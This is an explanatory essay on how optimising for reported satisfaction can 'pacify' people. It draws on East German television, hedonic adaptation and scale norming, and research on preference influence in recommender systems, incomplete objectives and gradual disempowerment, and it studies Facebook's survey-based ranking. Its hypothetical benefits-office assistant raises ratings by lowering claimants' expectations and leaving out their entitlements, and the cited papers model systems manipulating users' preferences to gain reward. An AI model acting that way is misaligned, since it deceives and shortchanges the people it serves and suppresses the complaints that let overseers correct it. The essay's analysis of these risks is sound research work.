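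Respondents rated three statements on a four-point scale. After adjustments for age, sex and parents' occupations, access to West German television raised agreement with "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by about 0.26 points. It raised belief in Marxism-Leninism, and agreement that the state used its power in line with the respondent's own views, by about 0.2 points each. These shifts are modest, but almost everyone had expected the opposite effect.

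Entertainment seems to be the main explanation. East Germany had few restaurants, cinemas and clubs, and West German television gave people something to do in the evenings. Access to it raised satisfaction with recreation options by 0.4 points on a five-point scale among the 1,148 respondents who answered that question. A rival explanation is that news about unemployment and crime in the West made the East look better. Viewers did feel slightly less attached to West Germany, but this effect was less than half as large as the one on recreation and could have been due to chance. The article's abstract says that viewers were "more satisfied with life in East Germany", though it gives a result only for satisfaction with recreation.

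People's behaviour changed as well as their survey answers. East Germans who applied for a visa to leave the country risked their jobs and sometimes prosecution, so few did it lightly. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district that couldn't receive West German television averaged 6.0 applications per 1,000 residents a year, while those with full or partial reception averaged 2.8. There were only 16 counties to compare, and television was clearly not the only influence, because East Berlin had good reception and the second-highest rate of the eight districts. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had put up an illegal satellite dish, local party officials reported that people were "much more content" and had withdrawn all their visa applications. The officials were pleading to keep the dish, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The national leadership largely legalised private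 dishes in August 1988 after reading reports of this kind.

The case shows that people can become less inclined to leave, and more favourable to those who govern them, without gaining any right to travel, speak or vote. The survey answers could not show that these rights were still missing. The case also shows how hard pacification is to identify. The programmes made people's evenings better, which was a real improvement in their lives, and someone who stays because home has become more enjoyable isn't necessarily being fooled. The programmes even widened people's options a little, and their news gave viewers more reason to object.

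Kern and Hainmueller acknowledge that the survey covered only young people, so they cannot prove that older East Germans reacted the same way. People may also have hidden their real opinions, but that would distort the comparison only if viewers hid them more than non-viewers did. An earlier survey from 1984 gave similar results, as did a comparison using a northern town that also lacked the signal. The Berlin Wall still fell nine months after the last questionnaires came in, so any support the government gained from television was not enough to save it.

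### Entertainment television and Italian voters

East Germans got their entertainment from broadcasters who had no wish to prop up the government, whereas in Italy the broadcaster's owner, Silvio Berlusconi, later ran for office. In *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei (2019) studied his commercial network, Mediaset, which reached some towns several years before others in the early 1980s. At that time it showed almost nothing but light entertainment. When Berlusconi first stood for election in 1994, people with early access were more likely to vote for his party, and the difference lasted through five elections.

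The effect came mainly from heavy viewers, the very young and the elderly. As adults, people who had grown up with the channels also did worse on literacy and numeracy tests and took less part in civic life. The three economists think this made them more receptive to populist rhetoric. Their study has no measure of wellbeing and Italians kept all their political rights, so it is not a full example of pacification. But unlike the East German surveys, it can show long-term effects, because it compares how towns voted long after the channels arrived. Years of pleasant and apparently unpolitical programming can affect how people later use their freedoms, though a satisfaction survey in 1985 would have recorded only that viewers liked the shows.

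### Adapting to a lasting loss

Even when a loss lowers people's reported wellbeing, the effect may fade as their feelings drift back towards their earlier level. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, and it also happens after changes for the better. It differs from the adaptive preferences of the fox and the tenant because a person can still want what they lost while feeling better than they did just after losing it.

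Disability provides the most evidence, because it is a serious loss that begins at a known time. In a famous early study, *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96, and a comparison group rated theirs at 3.82. The victims were happier than most people would guess but still a good deal less happy than the comparison group, although popular accounts often cite the study as proof that people recover completely.

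That study looked at people only once. Later researchers used household surveys repeated every year with the same people, so they could compare each person's answers before and after a disability. Richard Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, found that wellbeing dropped markedly in German and British data and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, found more recovery in Britain. They estimated that people regained about 30% of the lost life satisfaction after a severe disability and about 50% after a moderate one.

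So people adapt, but not completely, which helps the case for wellbeing as a target. If half or more of the drop persists for years, comparable harm from an AI system would show up in the data. But disability is an imperfect comparison for lost freedom. A person who can't climb stairs meets the problem every day, whereas a tenant who has lost the right to appeal meets it only when something goes wrong, and may not notice even then if she never knew of the right. An AI system could also remove options gradually over several years, leaving analysts no clear date on which to look for a drop.

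### How the same 7 can describe a worse life

A person's answer to a life satisfaction question depends on how her life is going and on what she takes the numbers to mean. That meaning can change, so part of the recovery in her answers after a loss may come from using a higher number for the same feeling. Mark Fabian, who studies wellbeing and public policy, calls this scale norming. In *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data for Welfare Analysis* (2022), he distinguishes it from adaptation, in which the person really does feel better.

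A small model makes the problem concrete. Suppose there were a fixed measure of how good a life is, running from 0 to 100, and that a woman answers surveys by placing her own life between the worst and the best that she can picture for herself:

answer = 10 × (her life − worst) / (best − worst)

In the first year, the worst life she can picture scores 20, and the best scores 90 because she might still qualify for a trade and move to another city. Her actual life scores 69, so her answer is 10 × (69 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 7.

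Five years later those routes have closed, the best life she can picture has dropped to 70, and her actual life has fallen to 55. She again answers 7, because 10 × 35 / 50 = 7. On her old scale she would have answered 5.

If her life had fallen only to 60, she would have answered 8, and the survey would have recorded an improvement. If it had not changed at all, she would have answered almost 10. In this model, closing off a person's best prospects directly raises her score because it lowers the standard by which she judges her life. The ladder question is especially prone to this effect because it defines 10 as the best possible life for the person answering.

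The scale can also stretch in the other direction, and this concerns Fabian most. People whose lives are improving raise their idea of what a 10 would be, and so give the same answer year after year. Much of the earlier evidence for shifting scales came from asking people to rate a past year again and getting a different rating from the one they gave at the time. Sceptics could reply that people had misremembered. Fabian designed two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, to make poor memory an unconvincing explanation, and still found signs that people's scales had moved.

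Nobody knows how large the shift usually is. The disability studies put some limit on it. If people always rescaled as fully as the woman in the example, their answers would have returned to the old level, and mostly they didn't. But the studies don't show how much of the 30% to 50% that did come back was people feeling better and how much was a change in what the numbers meant to them. People with disabilities also know what they have lost and can see others who still have it, whereas the woman's scale moved as far as it did because she no longer pictured the trade or the other city at all. A system that decides what people see each day has more influence than an accident does over which alternatives they picture.

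## How an optimiser can raise a score without improving lives

Imagine a benefits office that gives claimants a chat assistant and scores it by how satisfied they say they are, from 0 to 10. Suppose that a claimant's answer follows a simple rule:

satisfaction = 5 + outcome − expectation

Outcome is how well the office has dealt with a claimant's case, and expectation is how well the claimant thinks the office should deal with it. One claimant has an outcome of 4, because the office has paid only part of what it owes her. Her expectation is 6, and she answers 3.

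The assistant could resolve her claim by finding a missing payslip and sending a corrected file to a caseworker. That would raise her outcome to 6 and her answer to 5, and would use 4 units of staff time and computing. Or it could tell her, kindly and over several messages, that part-payment is normal and that she has done better than most. If that lowered her expectation to 3, her answer would rise to 6, and the assistant would have used 1 unit.

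Lowering the claimant's expectations raises the score more than resolving her claim would, and uses a quarter of the resources. With 4 units, the office could resolve one claim and gain 2 points, or lower the expectations of four such claimants and gain 12. The claimant misses out on the 2 points of outcome that a resolved claim would have brought her. She also stops believing that the office owes her more, a belief that would have led her to appeal. The office can now even treat her worse, because if her outcome fell to 3 she would still answer 5, the same answer she would have given if the assistant had resolved her claim and left her expectations alone.

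The rule also discourages the assistant from telling people their rights. A claimant who expects only 2 and gets 4 will answer 7. If the assistant explains that she is entitled to 6, her answer drops to 3. Anyone who picks the assistant's wording by its score will therefore tend to pick wording that leaves entitlements out, even if nobody at the office wants to keep claimants uninformed.

### Other ways to move the number

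An assistant can also raise satisfaction ratings by asking for them when people are in a good mood. It might tell a joke before asking, or wait until the day a payment arrives. A claimant who stays cheerful all week has benefited too, but if her cheer ends once she gives the rating, the office benefits from the higher score much more than she does from the brief lift in mood.

The average can rise without anyone changing their answer if different people answer. Two claimants who answer 3 and 7 average 5, but if the unhappier one stops using the office, the average becomes 7. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a similar effect in news. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, and the software that recommends its articles can record this as better performance.

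Finally, the office can neglect something the score doesn't measure. It could move staff from the appeals desk to the chat service, where their work affects the ratings.

### When a system changes the person who judges it

When a system lowers people's expectations or shifts their moods, it changes the wants, beliefs or feelings by which they judge its results. This is preference influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models it mathematically.

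The usual model of an AI system that acts over time is a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the system takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s′*, and a fixed reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) scores the result. The system tries to maximise the total reward. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of functions *R*<sub>θ</sub>, one for each "cognitive state" θ a person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action now helps determine both the next state of the world and the next θ. They define influence as changing the probabilities of the cognitive states a person passes through, compared with a system that does nothing.

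Their main example is a man called Bob, whose feed can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob values being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which he values each further exposure at 100.

Suppose the system scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Over ten steps, leaving him alone scores 10 × 10 = 100. Persuading him scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800. The best policy is therefore to persuade Bob, although he would have refused if asked. Feeds trained to maximise clicks over time work in roughly this way, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. A survey of people's current satisfaction has the same feature.

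Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the long-run average reward after the change, as judged by the changed person, is higher than the best available without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always make the change. The original person's objection counts only once, so the higher rewards eventually outweigh it, however strong it is.

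Adding up the steps assumes that 100 from the later Bob means the same as 100 from the earlier one. Someone who grants this might accept the conclusion, since Bob suffers one bad step and is then delighted for nine. But if the earlier Bob knew how the sum worked, he could rate the first exposure at −10,000 to protect himself, and the later Bob could raise his own figures in reply. A hedonist could avoid this problem by measuring pleasure directly, which ratings and clicks don't do.

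### Scoring by the preferences people started with

An obvious fix is to judge everything by Bob's original preferences. The system then leaves him alone, because the original Bob would not value the later exposures.

Scoring a system by what each person wants at the start makes those wants permanent. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when he signs up, the system will show him conspiracy theories indefinitely, and if he loses interest it will try to win him back. Asking him again every year may not help, because the system will have kept his answer the same. The benefits office would have a similar problem if it scored its assistant by the expectations claimants had on arrival. That would protect a claimant who arrives knowing her rights, but one who arrives expecting 2 would still count as a success at 7, however little the office had done for her.

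Scoring by initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that a system leaves people as they are. In another example, adapted from Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. An assistant that serves this initial preference will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though, once he is a poet, he rates that life at −10 per step.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in whose judgement counts. The table shows what a system should do under each one for Bob before he has seen any conspiracy content and for Derek before he has tried poetry.

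| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are at each step | Persuade him | Leave him alone |
| Final | The person as they are at the end | Persuade him | Push him into poetry |
| Initial | The person as they were at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
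| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become, all of whom must find the system at least as good as inaction | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

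All eight objectives have flaws. Most permit harmful influence in at least one example, and the two that reliably leave both men alone are so restrictive that in many settings they would prevent the system from doing anything. The privileged objective works if the designer picks the right version of the person, but the formula was supposed to settle which version that is.

No formula is likely to settle the question, as another example shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but she is glad of it once she is moving. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only ratings must treat the two cases alike, though many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. To tell the cases apart, a designer needs information that the ratings leave out, such as whether the influence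 works by deceiving the person.

These examples are deliberately small, and the designer in them knows exactly how people's evaluations change. Real designers have a harder task because they don't know this.

### Shorter horizons and penalties for shifting people

Engineers can limit how far ahead a system plans. Over two steps, persuading Bob earns −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the system persuades him. A short horizon can also prevent some kinds of influence that take many steps.

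But some influence raises the score immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and reduces the user's trust later, so a system that optimises only for the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Shortening the horizon removes the incentive to change people for later gains, but it also hides the delayed harm of whatever influence remains.

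Another approach is to penalise shifts in preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried this on simulated users in an earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They designed the simulation so that users' preferences could drift, and users with certain preferences chose more predictably and so engaged more. They trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over a longer period. A third also planned ahead, but its objective gave equal weight to how well the content users chose matched their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a feed of random content.

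| Content judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users towards one region of possible tastes. Judged by the preferences users started with, the choices it led them to make had slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty cut engagement by about 30% and more than doubled the sum. Since the third recommender was trained to maximise that sum, these results mainly show that the training worked and how much it reduced engagement.

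A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices. When they used this model both to train the unpenalised long-term recommender and to evaluate it, the model estimated the sum at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised recommender first. An auditor using such a model could therefore have picked the safer system while badly underestimating how much the other had shifted users' preferences.

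The penalty has a drawback for users too, because it treats both manipulation and learning something new as departures from the baseline. A benefits assistant trained this way might avoid persuading claimants to expect less, but it might also avoid telling them about entitlements they had never heard of. The researchers acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and that they designed the simulation to reward manipulation.

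### What the score leaves out

A system can do harm without changing anyone's preferences if its score omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this is bound to happen. In its model, people care about *L* attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the system's objective includes only *J* of them (*J* < *L*). Resources are limited, so the system cannot raise every attribute at once.

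They illustrate it with a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is finite, so the model requires the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100. The designer finds diversity and wellbeing hard to measure, so puts only revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

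Suppose the feed starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and wellbeing, and none of them can fall below zero. The squares add up to 100 and total value is 16. As the system shifts attention towards the two things it measures, revenue and engagement quality, it may pass through a point where all four stand at 5 and total value is 20. If it continues, it ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14. The measured part rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to about 14. Anyone who checked the feed when all four stood at 5 would have correctly concluded that optimising was making things better.

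The general theorem says that optimising an incomplete objective will eventually push total value below any level one cares to name. It needs several assumptions:

- The objective stays the same, and the system pursues it to the limit.
- Resources are scarce enough that pushing the world far in any direction ends in something impossible or something people dislike. Diminishing returns on each attribute help to bring this about.
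- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage.

The theorem doesn't establish how soon the decline begins, and a company that replaces its metrics every year may never reach it. The scarcity assumption matters most for freedom. A right of appeal that required no resources could survive any amount of optimisation for satisfaction. But in a benefits office, appeals and the services that claimants rate both take up caseworkers' hours. The result applies equally to an office that maximises claimants' options and leaves their wellbeing out of the score.

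Adding the missing items to the score may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), which builds on this model, finds conditions under which an objective can be badly harmful even though it includes every attribute that people care about.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing anything the objective leaves out. This works in the model but is hard in practice because nobody has a full list of those things. Designing systems to preserve people's options applies this remedy to one important omission. The other remedy is for people to inspect the results regularly and change the objective, adding whatever they now miss most. In the model, this guarantees steady improvement if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People must also remain able to change the objective,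 which they may not if the system pacifies them.

### Systems that never planned to change anyone

An AI system can change what its users want without planning to, and most deployed systems arguably don't plan. A model that ranks videos by predicted ratings, for example, doesn't represent its users' future wants, so it can't aim to alter them. But companies also choose between versions of a model by their scores, as Kuaishou did, and a version that alters those wants may score higher.

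Krueger and colleagues tested whether selecting the highest-scoring programs could bring back an incentive that training on immediate reward had hidden. In their simplest test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. A program trained only on immediate reward should learn to defect, and under ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then trained many such programs side by side and, at intervals, replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Many populations learned to cooperate, especially large ones. No program was trained to increase its next reward, but those that happened to cooperate more often had higher scores because of their earlier cooperation, so they survived the replacements.

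The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where showing readers a type of article made them more interested in it, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often. Selection made the recommenders more accurate, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of readers more quickly. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single type of reader. Only recommenders that correctly predicted clicks more than 60% of the time showed the extra drift, so the behaviour of weak systems may not predict what stronger ones will do.

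The benefits office could make the same mistake with ordinary product tests. Suppose its engineers test two versions of a message to new claimants, one of which adds that many claims fail. Claimants who read that version expect less and later give higher ratings, so the engineers keep it. Twenty such tests could produce an assistant that is very good at lowering expectations, even though nobody intended it and the software did no planning. A week-long test like Kuaishou's would credit a version for lowering expectations within days and miss any regret that came months later.

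Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the programs through different copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made itself. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

All of this shows that selection can influence preferences, not that it often does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who worked on both Carroll papers, argues that feeds built to maximise clicks change users' preferences to make them more predictable. zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, called this a bold and surprising claim and asked for evidence. A year later, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

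### When fewer people complain

When a system leads people to complain less, it can also hurt others who depend on the same institution. Suppose a faulty rule makes the benefits office refuse 1,000 valid claims a year. If 300 people appeal and win, managers will probably notice the pattern and correct the rule, which also helps the other 700. If the assistant has lowered expectations so far that only 20 appeal, their cases look like isolated mistakes and managers leave the rule in place.

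Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy depends on people who complain, because their complaints give the office the information it needs to correct its objective. The office must also have some reason to act on those complaints. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could weaken that reason too.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that people keep institutions roughly in line with their interests both deliberately, through votes, boycotts, strikes and lawsuits, and without trying, because institutions need them. Governments need workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and officials sometimes refuse. Companies need staff and customers. In the United States, pay for labour has long made up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy consists largely of people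 making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than voting to keep institutions responsive.

If AI systems took over most of this work, governments and companies could neglect people with less harm to themselves. The paper draws a historical comparison with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income. These states rely less on taxing their citizens, so they have less need to listen to them, and they can use the money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave in the same way. Paying everyone an income from those taxes would keep people fed, but it would also give the state power over citizens who no longer had similar power over it. Most citizens would then be in roughly the same position as the benefits claimant.

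This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Each company or ministry adopts AI because it is cheaper or better, and those that don't fall behind. Life may not get worse at first. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people enjoy economic growth, low crime and efficient public services while losing their influence over how any of it works. Reported wellbeing could stay high in such a society, so they propose measuring human influence directly, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems. In their more extreme scenario, people struggle to afford land, energy and food, though entertainment and drugs that produce pleasant moods may remain cheap. A satisfaction score might fall only at that stage, when people had little power left to respond.

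The argument is a forecast based on plausible incentives, and it could fail at several points. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Governments in many countries also court pensioners, who supply little labour, because pensioners vote.

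That last example suggests that deliberate pressure can keep institutions responsive even when they don't depend on people economically, as long as people use it. If institutions come to need people less, their responsiveness will depend more on votes, appeals and complaints. A satisfaction target that makes people less inclined to vote, appeal or complain would then do more damage than it does today.

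## Social media feeds ranked by what users say they like

Several social media companies already rank their feeds partly by what users tell them in surveys. They have tested the effects on millions of people, and outside researchers have run their own experiments. The results show how this kind of tuning changes a feed, but they show much less about how it affects people's readiness to choose, object or leave.

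### From a few answers to everyone's feed

Like Kuaishou, Facebook can survey only a tiny fraction of what people watch. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how Facebook predicts the missing answers for Reels, its short videos. Each day Facebook picks some viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer from 1 to 5. Engineers weight the answers to make up for the kinds of people who tend not to respond, convert each answer to a yes or a no, and train a small model to predict it. The small model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of how the user will behave. It estimates the probability that a user would be satisfied with a video, even if Facebook has never surveyed that user.

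The probability then enters the formula that orders the feed. A much simplified version would be:

score = predicted engagement + *w* × predicted satisfaction

Suppose a feed ranks videos by predicted engagement plus *w* times predicted satisfaction. One video has a predicted engagement of 0.6 and a predicted satisfaction of 0.3, and another has 0.4 and 0.7. The first ranks higher when *w* is 0, but the second ranks higher, by 1.1 to 0.9, when *w* is 1. They tie when *w* is 0.5, so whoever sets the weight decides which video people see. Facebook gives videos with high predicted satisfaction what it calls a modest boost, and demotes those with low predictions.

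In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. When the model predicts that a video matches someone's interests, that person still agrees only about 63% of the time, up from 48% under Facebook's earlier rules of thumb.

Other companies have similar trouble. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which were using surveys about individual items. One platform disclosed that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, which accounts for only 4% of the variation in those answers. The same model could also predict answers well for cat videos and badly for politics.

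### Who chooses the question

The workshop gives reasons to doubt Li and colleagues' assumption that questionnaire answers at Kuaishou directly reflect users' true satisfaction. Answers change a good deal with the wording. For example, people respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Most answers on five-point scales are 4 or 5, so YouTube once offered "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding" to spread them out.

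A company can also choose a survey question because it produces the answers the company wants. Several platforms had tried different wordings to find one whose answers matched the quality measures they already used. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company could use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change to the feed. They add that, according to former employees, Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may be a good idea, but in that case users were endorsing a decision the company had already made.

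Survey questions are more often judged by whether ranking posts on the answers brings people back. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They compared this question with others about whether a video was worth the user's time or matched their interests, using roughly 60,000 to 76,000 answers to each question from 18 countries. The new question best predicted whether users returned the next day, and a ranking model built on it improved retention in a 14-day test.

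Meta presents this as a more user-centred approach, and it does rest on what people say. But a survey question chosen because it predicts return visits is close to an engagement measure. If users were pleased with videos that helped them finish and put the phone down, a question that detected this would be unlikely to be chosen.

A company could also give survey answers a lot of weight in its ranking formula but keep only the versions of the formula that raise daily use. Cunningham and colleagues list clicks, views, daily users and quality scores among the usual metrics for deciding on launches and setting longer-term goals.

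### Why people watch more than they want to

Companies turned to surveys because what people do on a platform can be a poor guide to what they want from it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, they would more likely want it refilled.

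Their model gives each user two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and if an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise system 2, which is forward-looking, decides whether to stay. The model treats system 2's wishes as what the user really wants. It has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2.
- *W* is the value of what the user could have done with the time instead.
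- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 would still get something out of another one.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1 and carries the user along.

On average, a user sees 1/(1 − *q*) items before system 2 has had enough, and then *p*/(1 − *p*) more because system 1 keeps going. Her expected benefit from a visit is therefore:

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

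Suppose each item she wants is worth 2 to her, and every item takes time worth 1. She then gains 1 from each item she wants and loses 1 on each surplus item.

| Feed | Items she wants | Surplus items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*p* = 0.5) | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Better content (*p* = 0.5) | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |
| More compulsive content (*p* = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
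| Still more compulsive (*p* = 0.95) | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |

A company that measured only session length could not tell the second feed from the third, although one is worth seventeen times as much to her as the other. If the company kept making the feed more compulsive, sessions would lengthen until the net benefit fell below zero. System 2, which decides whether to open the app, would then stop opening it. This would explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

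The company in this model is trying to make users happy but misreads their behaviour. Even a small amount of other data, such as survey answers, could help it tell the feeds apart. Real platforms have faced something like the model's trade-off. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

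In the model, the user always knows, on reflection, what she wants, and the feed never changes it. The model therefore leaves out preference influence, including the possibility that a feed tuned to her considered answers would change those answers. She can also leave as soon as system 2 regains control. The user of the fourth feed is worse off but not pacified, because she still notices and quits.

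### Satisfied with the video, no happier with life

If better-rated videos made people's lives better, life satisfaction or general wellbeing should rise too. At the workshop, the platforms agreed that this is very hard to detect. Changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people differ from each other, and 0.05 of one is small.)

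Facebook introduced its "meaningful social interactions" ranking in 2018 in an attempt to serve people's wellbeing. It studied the effects but kept the results internal. According to leaked documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the change raised the share of people giving the top rating for satisfaction with Facebook by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had the new ranking and those who had gone six months without it.

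A company that tunes a feed to item ratings is mostly improving item ratings, so one should expect limited benefit or harm from any single change. This also means the company could not rely on a wellbeing survey to detect a modest loss, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. Experiments on individuals also miss how a ranking change affects publishers, or politics generally, once everyone has it.

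### Facebook turns politics down and up again

The case closest to pacification began in January 2021, when Facebook stopped recommending civic and political groups just after the attack on the US Capitol. In February it announced that it would test showing less politics to a small percentage of users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States. Stepanov and Gupta, in *Political Content in Feeds*, Facebook's running account of the changes, explain that users had said they didn't want political content to take over their feeds. Facebook planned to judge the tests by surveying the people in them. It exempted posts from official government agencies and services.

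By August Facebook was reporting positive results and extending the tests to four more countries. It put less weight on whether someone would comment on or share a political post, and more on whether they would react negatively to it. Axios' *Scoop* reported that survey answers would also count for more. In May 2022 Facebook said people in the tests had reported seeing less content they didn't find valuable, and in July it applied the changes worldwide.

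Between those announcements, Facebook tried something far more drastic. *Facebook wanted out of politics. It was messier than anyone expected* (Horwitz, Hagey and Glazer, 2023) describes it in the Wall Street Journal, based on internal documents. According to the passages that Election Law Blog reproduces, Mark Zuckerberg and the board were tired of accusations of bias and censorship, and in late 2021 they told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Views of news from publishers that Facebook rated as high quality then fell more than views of less trusted outlets. Complaints about misinformation rose, donations to charity through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022, and users disliked the change.

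The Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs* reports that the fall for outlets such as CNN and Fox News was 40% to 60%, and that Zuckerberg ended the experiment by late June 2022. Its summary says engagement with less trustworthy outlets rose, but the Journal's own text says views of those outlets fell by less.

Facebook's researchers had already found, according to an internal presentation quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is …*, that most users wanted as much civic content as they were getting, or more. Users objected to the divisiveness and misinformation within it. "People want less politics" was therefore a poor summary of their views, and a company acting on it would remove a good deal that they valued. The muting also failed to improve Facebook's reputation. Around 60%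 of American users thought Facebook was bad for politics both before and after the changes.

The milder policy continued. In April 2023 Facebook said that it was giving more weight to surveys about what people found informative, meaningful or worth their time, and that politics made up less than 3% of what people saw. In September 2024 it began offering a setting that let users ask for more political content.

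In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that civic content was coming back to Facebook, Instagram and Threads. He explained, "We're getting feedback that people want to see this content again" (Daring Fireball, 2025). By May, the default had switched from less politics to more, so Facebook was describing the same setting as a way to see less.

Defaults matter here because few people change them. An internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite compared two defaults for a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When the setting was off by default, 0.72% of users turned it on, and when it was on by default, 35% left it on.

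Facebook has since made its controls easier to use. Users can now add or remove interests by typing a request to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The feature arrived in October 2026. It covers both the main feed and Reels (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). Participants at the 2024 workshop had hoped that generative AI would make such controls possible, but they doubted that many people would write whole sentences when so few used simple buttons.

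### Did Facebook pacify its users?

A policy counts as pacification only if reported wellbeing holds steady or rises. The evidence on this is thin and differs between the two policies. People in the milder tests gave favourable answers about their feeds, but those answers measure satisfaction with the feed rather than how their lives are going. Users disliked the drastic version, so it does not meet the definition and was closer to suppression. Their dislike seems to have helped end it.

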